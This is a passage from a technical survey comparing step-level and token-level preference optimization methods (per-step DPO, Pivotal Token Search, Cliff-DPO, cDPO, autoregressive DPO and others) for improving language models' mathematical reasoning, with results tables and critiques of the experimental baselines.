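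A later paper, *GPO* (2025), proves a similar equivalence for pairs labelled by advantage. Its method, which also concentrates on critical steps, scored about 1 to 7 points higher than plain DPO on seven tests.

### What the eightfold gain measures

Setlur and colleagues varied the number of synthetic problems and plotted test error for each kind of training. The baseline for all the multiples they report is supervised training on the correct solutions from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini.

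| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on the large models' correct solutions | Baseline |
| Supervised, on the model's own correct solutions | As good as the baseline with 2 times the data |
| Standard DPO on whole solutions | No better than the baseline |
| Per-step DPO | As good as the baseline with 8 times the data |

A model's own correct solutions, without any wrong ones, thus account for a factor of two. For this comparison, the researchers sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model and kept up to four correct ones. Even with only one per problem, training on the model's own solutions beat training on the large models' solutions by more than 1%, probably because a model more easily fits text it wrote itself. Per-step DPO added a further factor of four.

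Using eight times as much data also improves accuracy less than one might expect. In the researchers' fit, the baseline's error rate falls roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic problems. Multiplying $D$ by eight therefore removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A model that fails half of the MATH problems would still fail about 45% of them. The saving counts synthetic problems, which cost money to generate, but not the computing time for the rollouts.

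Standard DPO did poorly even though the researchers tuned $\beta$ for it. Pal and colleagues had suggested pairing each correct solution with the wrong one that differed most in wording. This helped somewhat but fell short of per-step DPO.

Setlur and colleagues favor the explanation that correct solutions contain bad steps, which imitation then reinforces. In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that. One of the model's solutions includes the false step that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, but never uses that figure and correctly concludes that she needs $5 more. To test the explanation, the researchers inserted such steps into correct solutions. The model trained on these altered solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model that had written the originals, but applying per-step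 DPO to the worse model raised its accuracy by more than 6%. The fuller version of the method, which also cuts correct solutions at bad steps, had a lower error on MATH than the basic version at every dataset size.

These experiments support the idea that the location of the cut matters, but cutting also shortens the rejected response. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with a longer rejected response tend to make the chosen response less probable, so part of the gain over standard DPO could come from reducing this likelihood displacement. Cutting the same solutions at random steps would help separate the two effects, as would a comparison with RPO, the version of DPO with a log-likelihood term. Setlur and colleagues note that random pairing of right and wrong solutions needs additional loss terms to work well.

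They also tested per-step DPO on a toy task in which a model had to write out a path through a star-shaped graph. Only the first node after the centre is hard to choose, since the rest can be copied from the input. Per-step DPO cut the test error sharply when it started from a lightly fine-tuned model, but gave no improvement when it started from a model that had memorized its training graphs. The memorizing model nearly always succeeded on those graphs, so the credit estimated from rollouts was about the same for the hard node as for the easy ones. For the same reason, credit assignment may work poorly on mathematics problems that a model has seen too often in fine-tuning.

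### Asking a judge for the error, or planting one

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a wrong step with a correct one after the same correct opening. It uses a stronger model such as GPT-4, rather than rollouts, to find the first wrong step. Training on about 10,000 such pairs for fewer than 500 training steps raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 3 points in models with more than 70 billion parameters. This gain is measured against the starting model, so it does not show how much the choice of step contributed. Steps written by the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, which differ too much from what the model would normally write.

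A judge finds the visible mistake, but Lin and colleagues showed that the outcome is often decided elsewhere. Xu, Mao and colleagues object instead, in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), that Step-DPO learns nothing from all the other steps. They train a separate model to score every step and use all the scores.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, avoid the search by causing the error themselves. They keep a correct solution up to a random step, then let the model continue at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a sudden jump produced garbled text. If the continuation ends in a wrong answer, it becomes the rejected response and the rest of the original solution becomes the chosen one, with the shared opening included in the prompt. The researchers mix these pairs with ordinary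 pairs of whole solutions.

To check that the gain did not come from extra data, they also ran DPO with about the same total number of pairs. The table gives the higher of the two DPO scores on each test.

| Starting model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Step-Controlled | MATH, DPO | MATH, Step-Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the researchers' own version | 79.0% | 80.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 81.4% | 81.7% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
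| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 79.2% | 80.4% | 42.9% | 43.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.2% | 88.5% | 57.6% | 58.1% |

All eight differences favour planted errors, but most are small. With 1,319 test problems, a GSM8K score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and only the 2-point gain on MATH clearly stands out. The gains may be small because raising the temperature produces tokens that the model would seldom write at its normal setting, which leaves less to gain from making them rarer. The error can also come several steps after the temperature rises, in which case the rejected response still contains sound steps.

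### Pivotal Token Search in Phi-4

When Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, it used preference pairs in which each response was a single token. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution that reached the right answer despite containing a harmful token, "(a)", to which the model had given a probability of only 0.12. If DPO used this solution as the chosen response, it would raise the score of "(a)". It would raise that score even more than the score of "negative", the token that had rescued the solution, because "negative" had a probability of 0.31 and DPO changes an unlikely token's score more than a likely one's.

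Their method, Pivotal Token Search, finds such tokens by estimating the success probability before and after a stretch of text. If the change is below a threshold, the search leaves that stretch alone. Otherwise it splits the stretch in two and repeats the procedure on each part, until only single tokens are left.

Take the wrong solution "17 × 6 = 112, 112 + 5 = 117", with a success probability of 0.80 at the start and a threshold of 0.2:

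1. Over all eleven tokens, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0, so the search splits the solution after "112".
2. Over ", 112 + 5 = 117" it falls only from 0.05 to 0, so the search stops there.
3. Over "17 × 6 = 112" it falls from 0.80 to 0.05, so the search splits this part again.
4. Over "17 ×" nothing changes. Two more splits of "6 = 112" isolate the token "112".

This takes estimates at six positions instead of twelve, and the saving grows with the length of the solution. But a fall and a later recovery within the same stretch can cancel out, and the search then misses both. Tests by Ko and colleagues suggest that this happens often. When they compared success probabilities only at the ends of fixed chunks, they found 41% of all cliff tokens with chunks of 4 tokens and 35% with chunks of 32. Pivotal Token Search chooses its stretches differently, so it may miss more or fewer cliff tokens.

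For each pivotal position, the training prompt consists of the problem and the solution so far. The chosen response is a single token that raises the probability of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it. Both come from rollouts already generated during the search. The team used only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard questions.

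The rejected token is often not a mistake. In one pair, the model chose between multiplying both sides of an equation by each denominator separately and cross-multiplying directly. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. Training on such a pair teaches the model to choose methods it can carry out reliably, which a judge looking for errors could not teach it.

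Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO after supervised fine-tuning. The first used about 250,000 pairs, nearly all from Pivotal Token Search, including 77,000 on mathematics. The second used about 850,000 pairs of complete responses, which GPT-4o had rated for accuracy, style and detail. Abdin and colleagues also tested the second round without the first. MGSM in the table is a set of grade-school math problems in several languages.

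| Training | MATH | MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.1% | 80.8% |
| Plus single-token round | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Plus whole-response round | 77.6% | 81.5% |
| Plus both rounds | 80.4% | 80.6% |

The whole gain on MATH came from the single-token round, which scored 2.9 points higher than the whole-response round. That difference is far more than chance would explain if the score covers all 5,000 test problems. Neither round made much difference on the easier MGSM problems.

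This is some of the best evidence for single-token pairs in a large training effort, but the two rounds differ in more than response length. The pivotal pairs came from problems with known answers, and success in rollouts determined their labels. In the whole-response round, a language model's ratings determined the labels, and those ratings were based partly on style. Pairing right and wrong solutions to the same 77,000 mathematics examples would have shown how much of the gain came from isolating the token.

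### Cliff-DPO

Ko and colleagues made a closer comparison by drawing single-token pairs and whole-solution pairs from the same problems. They searched solutions to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems for cliff tokens. To build the single-token pairs, they used each cliff token as the rejected response and every candidate token that was not a cliff as a chosen response. They called the method Cliff-DPO and trained separate versions on deterministic, uncertain and sampled-off cliffs, and on combinations of these.

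For comparison, they ran ordinary DPO on pairs of whole solutions. They also re-ran cDPO, which gives less weight to tokens in wrong solutions when those tokens are unlikely to have caused the failure. Each table cell gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500, in that order, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 78.2 / 48.1 | 39.3 / 36.0 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 57.0 / 51.6 |
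| DPO | 83.2 / 78.4 / 47.6 | 40.8 / 35.7 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 56.6 / 52.6 |
| cDPO | 84.7 / 81.7 / 49.1 | 45.1 / 41.4 / 26.3 | 66.4 / 61.4 / 54.0 |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1 / 78.1 / 48.5 | 41.5 / 36.2 / 26.6 | 63.7 / 57.3 / 51.9 |
| Uncertain cliffs | 84.6 / 79.6 / 50.8 | 44.5 / 37.4 / 27.9 | 66.8 / 62.0 / 53.7 |
| Sampled-off cliffs | 83.1 / 78.3 / 49.1 | 45.6 / 40.4 / 29.6 | 66.8 / 62.9 / 54.9 |
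| Uncertain and sampled-off | 83.9 / 79.8 / 49.8 | 45.3 / 39.4 / 29.2 | 66.3 / 63.0 / 56.1 |
| All cliffs | 84.5 / 79.8 / 50.5 | 45.6 / 39.0 / 28.1 | 65.6 / 61.0 / 54.5 |

The versions of Cliff-DPO used between 3,900 and 66,388 tokens in the loss, compared with 2.0 to 2.9 million for DPO and 3.2 to 7.3 million for cDPO. These counts exclude the rollouts used to find the cliffs, which made up most of the computation.

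With all cliff types together, Cliff-DPO beat DPO on every test for every model. Averaged over the three tests, the gain was 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and about 3 points for each of the smaller models. Cliff-DPO's average was within 0.3 points of cDPO's for all three models, with Cliff-DPO always ahead on MATH500 and cDPO always ahead on GSM1K. The best single version of Cliff-DPO beat cDPO by about a point on the two smaller models, but the best version differed between models, and nobody could have known in advance which it would be.

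### Unequal training settings

The DPO scores are low partly because this DPO training was light. For Llama-3.1-8B, the settings Ko and colleagues list work out as follows:

| Setting | DPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4,006 | 6,062 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs per update | 64 | 8 |
| Updates, approximately | 63 | 2,270 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00004 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 1.0 |

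cDPO made about 36 times as many updates as DPO and used 40 times the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Both sets of values follow the papers that introduced the methods, so the comparison is between published recipes. It can't show that cDPO's token weights caused its lead over DPO.

Cliff-DPO's settings are closer to DPO's. On Llama-3.1-8B the two methods used the same learning rate, $\beta$ and number of pairs per update, so the 1.9-point gain on that model is the most informative. On the two smaller models, Cliff-DPO used five times DPO's learning rate. Ko and colleagues report that DPO got worse with Cliff-DPO's settings, so those settings alone do not explain the gap. However, they tried only one alternative setting for DPO, and they did not compare Cliff-DPO with RPO.

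### Cliff types and the number of tokens

Training on deterministic cliffs left Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged and raised the smaller models' scores by about 1 point on average, compared with 3 to 5 points for the other two types. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the model's near-certainty at these positions. The average probability of deterministic cliff tokens was 99.9% before training, and training lowered it by at most 0.06 percentage points. One would also expect small gains if most deterministic cliffs are false detections, as the rule for success curves implies.

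But the three types also supplied different amounts of data. For Llama-3.2-1B, deterministic cliffs supplied 3,900 tokens and sampled-off cliffs supplied 47,266. Ko and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the same number of tokens for each type. The table shows averages over GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500.

| Model | Tokens per type | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
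| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,618 | 69.6% | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3,900 | 34.8% | 34.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5,538 | 57.6% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

With equal budgets, uncertain and sampled-off cliffs keep an advantage of about half a point on Llama-3.1-8B and one point on Qwen3-0.6B. On Llama-3.2-1B the advantage disappears, and deterministic cliffs do best on both GSM8K and GSM1K. Ko and colleagues suggest that 3,900 tokens may be too few for this model. Using the full data raised its GSM8K score by a further 3.8 points with uncertain cliffs and 5.4 points with sampled-off cliffs.

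Most of the difference between cliff types in the main results therefore comes from the amount of data. The types still matter, since a method that finds more usable positions has an advantage. But there is only weak evidence that a model learns more from one uncertain cliff than from one deterministic cliff.

Training Llama-3.2-1B on 3,900 tokens from deterministic cliffs raised its GSM8K score by 2.2 points, more than DPO did with 2.3 million tokens, yet barely changed the probability of the targeted cliff tokens. The gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in style or in how the model finishes its answers. Some of the gain from the other cliff types may have the same source.

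Training also lowered the probability of cliff tokens only slightly on cliffs outside the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on uncertain cliffs lowered the average probability of uncertain cliff tokens from 56.4% to 54.9%, and training on sampled-off cliffs lowered that of sampled-off cliff tokens by only 0.09 percentage points. The largest drop from training on the same type of cliff was in Qwen3-0.6B, where the average for uncertain cliff tokens fell from 63.0% to 58.0%. In the accuracy tests on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500, the models always output the most probable token, so a shift of this size changes an answer only where two candidates were almost tied. Single-token training clearly improved these models, but it may not have done so by making them avoid cliffs.

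### Results on AIME 2025

Single-token training made no reliable difference on AIME 2025. Ko and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems and averaged the results. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.7% before training and 0.5% to 0.6% after Cliff-DPO, and Llama-3.2-1B never exceeded 0.2%. Only Qwen3-0.6B changed notably, going from 2.0% to 4.7% after training on uncertain and sampled-off cliffs combined. Adding the deterministic cliffs to that training set lowered the score to 1.3%. The increase to 4.7% amounts to less than one problem out of 30, and some of these scores had standard errors above one percentage point.

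All the training pairs came from grade-school problems, and all three models almost always fail on AIME, so these figures can't show whether pairs from harder problems would help a stronger model.

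## Experiments with a weight on every token

Training on single-token pairs discards the rest of both solutions. Other methods keep the whole solutions and give each token its own weight in the loss. Setting these weights by running 64 rollouts at every token would take too much compute for thousands of problems, so these methods mostly derive them from model probabilities or gradients.

### The contrastive score in cDPO

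In cDPO, Lin and colleagues look for the tokens that caused a failure by comparing two models trained on solutions chosen from 64 samples per problem. They train the positive model on one randomly chosen correct solution per problem. They train the negative model on one wrong solution for each of the most common wrong answers, using just enough answers to cover half of the wrong solutions. For example, if three of ten wrong solutions end in one answer, two end in another and the other five all differ, the two repeated answers cover half, so the negative model is trained on one solution for each of them.

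Both models then read every wrong solution and assign a probability to each of its tokens. The score of token $y_t$ is

$$s_t=\frac{1}{Z_t}\cdot\frac{P^{+}(y_t)^{1+\kappa}}{P^{-}(y_t)^{\kappa}},$$

where $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities under the positive and negative models, given the text so far. $Z_t$ makes the scores of all possible tokens at that position add up to one, and $\kappa$, which Lin and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of the contrast. The score enters the DPO margin on the rejected side only:

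$$m=\beta\left[\sum_t a_t^{w}-\sum_t(1-s_t)\,a_t^{l}\right].$$

Suppose that after "17 × 6 =" the positive model gives "102" a probability of 0.9 and "112" a probability of 0.1, while the negative model gives each 0.5. The scores before normalization are 0.81/0.5 = 1.62 for "102" and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for "112". Dividing by $Z_t$ gives "112" a score of 0.012 and a weight of 0.99. Later, both models give "+" a probability of 0.99 after "112, 112", so its weight is only 0.01. The penalty therefore falls almost entirely on the wrong product rather than on the correct addition.

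However, the method also gives large weights to tokens that are merely hard to predict. Where the two models agree, the contrast cancels and the score equals the token's probability, so a harmless token with a probability of 0.3 under both models gets a weight of 0.7. DPO already changes the logits of unlikely tokens more than those of likely ones, and cDPO widens this difference whether or not the token contributed to the failure.

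Lin and colleagues leave the chosen solution unweighted because favouring some of its tokens could lower the probability of other valid ones. On balance, this also pushes up the probability of the shared opening, as the log-likelihood term does in RPO. cDPO therefore partly protects against likelihood displacement even if its scores miss the mistake. In the GSM8K training curves for Llama-3-8B, the chosen solutions became less probable under DPO and more probable under RPO and cDPO. The rejected solutions lost more probability under cDPO than under RPO.

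### How much cDPO adds to RPO

Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy over the three models. TDPO, Zeng and colleagues' method, penalizes drift from the reference model at every token.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 70.1% | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 71.3% | 30.5% |
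| Imitation, then TDPO | 71.7% | 30.8% |
| DPO | 70.5% | 29.4% |
| RPO | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

cDPO scored 6.7 points above DPO on GSM8K and 4.0 points above it on MATH500. RPO, which has no token labels, achieved 4.9 and 2.9 points of those gains, or nearly three-quarters. At most, the remaining 1.8 and 1.1 points show the benefit of weighting tokens.

cDPO's lead over RPO varied by model and benchmark. On GSM8K, it was 0.4 points for Llama-3-8B, 1.1 for Llama-3-70B and 4.0 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. On MATH500, the leads for the same models were 1.2, 1.8 and 0.2 points, or six, nine and one of the 500 problems. Lin and colleagues mark all of cDPO's scores as statistically significant at p < 0.005. A lead of one problem cannot reach that level, so at least that test must have used a weaker baseline than RPO. They do not say how many training runs each score represents.

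Lin and colleagues also used a higher learning rate for cDPO (0.00004) than for every baseline (0.00002), reasoning that weights below 1 shrink the updates. But the chosen solution's weights are still 1, so the higher rate doubles the initial updates from its tokens. An RPO run at the higher rate would show how much of the remaining lead comes from the weights.

cDPO's gain over DPO also depends on who trains the DPO baseline. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) followed the same recipe for GSM8K, including the two learning rates. Their DPO version of Llama-3-8B scored 64.4% on GSM8K, compared with 59.6% in the original experiment. They list the same 67.9% for cDPO that Lin and colleagues reported, so cDPO's lead on this model shrinks from 8.3 points to 3.5. The 4.8-point difference between the two DPO baselines is larger than cDPO's lead over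 RPO on any model.

Across the four models that Oi and colleagues tested, cDPO beat DPO by an average of 3.2 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on MATH500, where it did worse than DPO for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In their later re-run, Ko and colleagues also used a much higher learning rate for cDPO than for DPO, so their results do not settle the question either.

### Other sources of token weights

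**TDPO** changes the margin without giving tokens different weights. With $D$ as the sum, over all positions of a response, of the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token distribution to the trained model's, its basic form is

$$m=\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\beta(D_w-D_l).$$

The margin now also grows when the model stays closer to the reference model along the rejected solution. In Lin and colleagues' tests, this change improved on DPO by only 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH500 when both methods started from the same model. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on chat preferences and tested them on GSM8K. TDPO scored 6.2 points below DPO for Mistral 7B and 0.9 above it for Llama 3 8B. Controlling drift at each token does not seem to improve mathematical performance reliably.

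**TIS-DPO** gives each token an importance weight based on the gap between the probabilities that two contrasting models assign to it. Developers can create the contrast by using different prompts or by training two separate models. This resembles cDPO's comparison of a positive and a negative model. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, TIS-DPO scored within a point of DPO on GSM8K for both models tested.

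**TGDPO** uses token rewards from a separately trained teacher model to guide training. Its results are for chat, and they are weak evidence about mathematics because a teacher trained to recognize helpful conversation may not be able to identify the wrong number in a calculation.

**Se-DPO** recomputes its weights during training. Its derivation treats each token's log-ratio as a noisy estimate of that token's reward and solves for the weights that give the least noisy total. The ideal weight is proportional to the size of the reward divided by the variance of the noise. In practice, a small network sets the weight from the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's entropy at that position. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4% of training.

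The tests in *Se-DPO* also cover only chat. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one of the two sources of preference labels, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test scored by a language model, while DPO won 40.8%. Freezing the weights after the initial period gave 41.2%. But on MT-Bench, another chat test, Se-DPO scored 6.9 out of 10 and DPO scored 8.2. The weight may also suit mathematics poorly, because it depends on how far a token's probability has already moved, which need not match the token's effect on the answer. For example, a change of wording can have as large a log-ratio as a corrected number.

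**Frequent-token masking** is the simplest of these schemes. Saini and colleagues remove about 50 of the most common token types from the preference score and leave all other weights at 1. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4% to 53.1%, while removing 50 random types gave 50.2%. Raising the cut-off to about 100 types lowered the win rate to 42.7%.

On arithmetic, this mask could remove the mistake itself from the loss. When Saini and colleagues applied the same cut-off to chat data with the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, the list of frequent token types included the equals sign and the digits 0 to 5. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so if a response gave "112" instead of "102", every digit of both numbers would be masked and the loss would contain no direct signal about either one.

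### Weights from gradient alignment

*GAW-PO* asks whether penalizing a token in the rejected solution would undo something that the chosen solution teaches. To measure this, it compares gradients. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that would make rejected token $t$ more probable, $g_{\text{pair}}$ the combined gradient for the chosen solution in the same pair, and $g_{\text{all}}$ the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. The score and weight are

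$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t,g_{\text{all}}\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

A token whose gradient points the same way as the chosen solution's gets a low weight. In the arithmetic example, "+" should get a low weight because both solutions contain it in similar contexts. The numbers "102" and "112" compete for the same position, so raising the probability of one lowers the other's, and their gradients tend to point in opposite directions. If "+" has the largest score in the response and "112" has −0.6 times that score, "+" gets a weight of 0.27 and "112" gets 0.65.

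The weights always lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so every rejected token, including the mistake, loses some of its penalty. As in cDPO, this tilts training towards the chosen solution regardless of where the mistake is. But here the researchers tested whether that tilt explained the gain. Random weights and uniform weights with the same average both did worse than the gradient-based ones, which suggests that the placement of the weights contributed to the gain.

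They trained the 7B Instruct version of Olmo 3 on about 209,000 preference pairs covering many kinds of task. The scores below are averages over three runs with different seeds. Omega is another mathematics test set. TI-DPO and AAO are two more token-weighting methods. TI-DPO weights a token by how strongly the output depends on it, and AAO gives less weight to tokens that closely match a token in the other response.

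| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| DPO | 68.7% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| TIS-DPO | 69.4% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| TI-DPO | 69.3% | 6.5% | 8.4% | 12.1% |
| AAO | 68.6% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| GAW-PO | 70.4% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 11.6% |

GAW-PO beat DPO by 1.7 points on MATH, a large margin compared with the standard deviations between runs of 0.2 to 0.4 points. On the harder tests, it beat DPO by about a point on AIME 2024 but fell slightly behind on AIME 2025 and Omega. The largest gains were outside mathematics, including 4.4 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

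All these runs used $\beta=0.1$, which was not the best value for either method. DPO's average over all 11 benchmarks peaked at around $\beta=0.02$ and collapsed at much lower values. GAW-PO kept improving down to $\beta=0.002$, the lowest value tested. It averaged 47.8% there, up from 42.0% at $\beta=0.1$, and beat DPO's best result. The weights seem to help mainly by letting the model move further from the reference model without harming its performance, so a comparison at a single value of $\beta$ can miss most of the benefit.

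### One preference for a solution or one for each token

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued that token weighting does not go far enough in TDPO and TIS-DPO, and Oi and colleagues argued the same about TDPO, TGDPO and cDPO. These methods all adjust the terms in the margin but then put the whole margin through one Bradley–Terry comparison, so they still model preference between complete responses.

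The factor shared by every token affects when learning stops. If training separates the final answers "107" and "117" enough to make the margin 4, then with $\beta=0.1$ this factor falls from 0.05 to 0.0018, even on "112", whose own probability may barely have changed. A token weight can only multiply this smaller factor.

Autoregressive DPO, the method of Oi and colleagues, instead makes a separate comparison at each position:

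$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_t^{w}-a_t^{l})\big).$$

The sum has moved outside the logarithm. Progress on the final answer now reduces the factor only at that position, and "102" against "112" keeps its own. If the whole response counts as a single unit, the loss is ordinary DPO again. (Saini and colleagues call their frequency mask Anisotropic DPO, and both papers use the abbreviation ADPO.)

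TBPO, from Nguyen and colleagues, also compares tokens one by one but corrects for the different text before them. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_t^{w}-a_t^{l}-b_t)\big),$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. The correction $b_t$ is negative when the chosen solution already has better prospects than the rejected one. For example, suppose the success probability is 0.99 after "102" and 0.05 after "112". With $\beta=1$, an accurate correction would lower the initial factor on the next tokens from 0.5 to about 0.28. The correct addition in the wrong solution would still lose probability, but less than without the correction. One version of TBPO trains a small network to estimate $b_t$, and the other estimates it from KL divergences.

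Both methods define the probability that one response beats another as the product of its chances of winning at every position, which is a strong assumption about what a label means. For two equally good solutions of eleven tokens, that product is 1/2,048 in each direction, so the two probabilities add up to about 0.001 instead of 1. The formula is closer to the probability that the chosen solution wins at every position. In the arithmetic pair, the "+" in the correct solution would have to beat the identical "+" in the wrong one. Separate comparisons therefore change how long training keeps adjusting each token's probability, but they alone do not identify the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a naive split could favour tokens that look good locally but lead to a worse response, and they present the correction as a way to reduce that risk.

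TBPO outscored DPO on GSM8K after training on chat preferences. The version with the small network scored 39.3% with Mistral 7B and 78.9% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 34.9% and 74.2% for DPO. The other version scored almost the same. The training data came from a general chat dataset, not from pairs of right and wrong solutions, so the gains probably did not come from better detection of mathematical mistakes. Training token by token may instead have preserved or brought out an ability the models already had.

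### Groups of eight, four, two and one tokens

Oi and colleagues ran the most direct test of granularity by varying the size of the unit in their loss. They divided both responses into groups of $k$ tokens, summed the log-ratios within each group and made one comparison per group. They trained all the models on GSM8K with the same learning rate. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH500.

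| Unit of comparison | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response (DPO) | 64.4 / 18.0 | 77.0 / 39.8 | 87.0 / 53.8 | 67.8 / 32.0 |
| Eight tokens | 65.0 / 18.2 | 76.9 / 40.0 | 87.8 / 54.2 | 68.4 / 32.0 |
| Four tokens | 66.3 / 17.4 | 77.4 / 40.8 | 88.5 / 54.2 | 68.2 / 32.0 |
| Two tokens | 66.6 / 18.6 | 77.6 / 41.2 | 88.2 / 54.2 | 70.1 / 33.6 |
| One token | 66.4 / 18.0 | 78.1 / 39.8 | 88.5 / 54.4 | 70.4 / 34.8 |

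On GSM8K, the average over the four models rose as the groups got smaller, from 74.0% for whole responses to 74.5%, 75.1%, 75.6% and 75.8%. Groups of two were enough for most of the improvement. On MATH500, moving from whole responses to single tokens made no difference for Llama-3-8B or Gemma-3-12B, but added 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for DeepSeek-Math-7B.

Oi and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between runs in this comparison. For DPO and the main version of their method, the standard deviations over three runs were at most 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.2 to 0.7 points on MATH500. If the variation here was similar, the GSM8K gains of 1.1 to 2.6 points are probably real, but on MATH500 only the gain for DeepSeek-Math-7B is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

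Smaller groups also strengthen training. Suppose two solutions have 100 tokens each, and their log-ratios differ by 0.1 at every position. With $\beta=1$, the value used here, DPO's margin is 10, which shrinks the factor that scales its gradient from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.00005. A comparison of single tokens has a margin of only 0.1, so its factor is still 0.475. Some of the benefit could come from this longer-lasting gradient rather than from finer credit assignment.

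Oi and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 with both DPO and their main version of Autoregressive DPO, which partly checks whether the choice of $\beta$ explains the gap between them. Autoregressive DPO's best GSM8K score was higher than DPO's by 4.2 points for Llama-3-8B, 1.1 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.8 for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, DPO did best at 0.5, the lowest value tried, so an even lower one might have narrowed the gap.

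The main version divides each response into 256 parts of roughly equal length. Many GSM8K solutions have fewer than 256 tokens, and the amount of text in Lin and colleagues' rollouts implies an average of roughly 135 for Llama-3-8B, so most parts contain one token or none. This version therefore differs from the single-token version mainly in which tokens the loss compares. It matches them by relative position in the solution instead of by their count from the start. With this version, Llama-3-8B scored 68.1% on GSM8K and 21.0% on MATH500, 1.7 and 3.0 points higher than with the single-token version. How the loss lines up two solutions may therefore matter as much as the size of the unit.

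Oi and colleagues also added cDPO's token weights to their main version. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and by 3.6 points for both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. On MATH500, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B lost 0.8 points each, while Qwen3-8B gained 1.8 and DeepSeek-Math-7B gained 2.0. The weighted version again had twice the learning rate, so it is unclear from these results whether locating errors adds anything to finer comparisons. Oi and colleagues did not use RPO as a baseline.

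### Gains on mathematics tests

The table gives gains in percentage points, averaged over the models in each row unless the row lists them separately. It omits TGDPO, Se-DPO and the frequency mask because their results are for chat.

| Method | Models | Training data | Baseline | Gain | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO, Lin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and 70B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K and MATH | RPO | GSM8K +1.8, MATH500 +1.1 | Not stated |
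| cDPO, Oi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | DPO | GSM8K +3.2, MATH500 +0.5 | 3 |
| TDPO, Lin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and 70B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K and MATH | DPO after imitation | GSM8K +0.4, MATH500 +0.3 | Not stated |
| TIS-DPO, *GAW-PO* | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Mixed tasks | DPO | MATH +0.7, AIME 2025 +0.1 | 3 |
| GAW-PO | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Mixed tasks | DPO | MATH +1.7, AIME 2025 −0.4 | 3 |
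| TBPO with small network | Mistral 7B; Llama 3 8B | Chat | DPO | GSM8K +4.5; +4.7 | Not stated |
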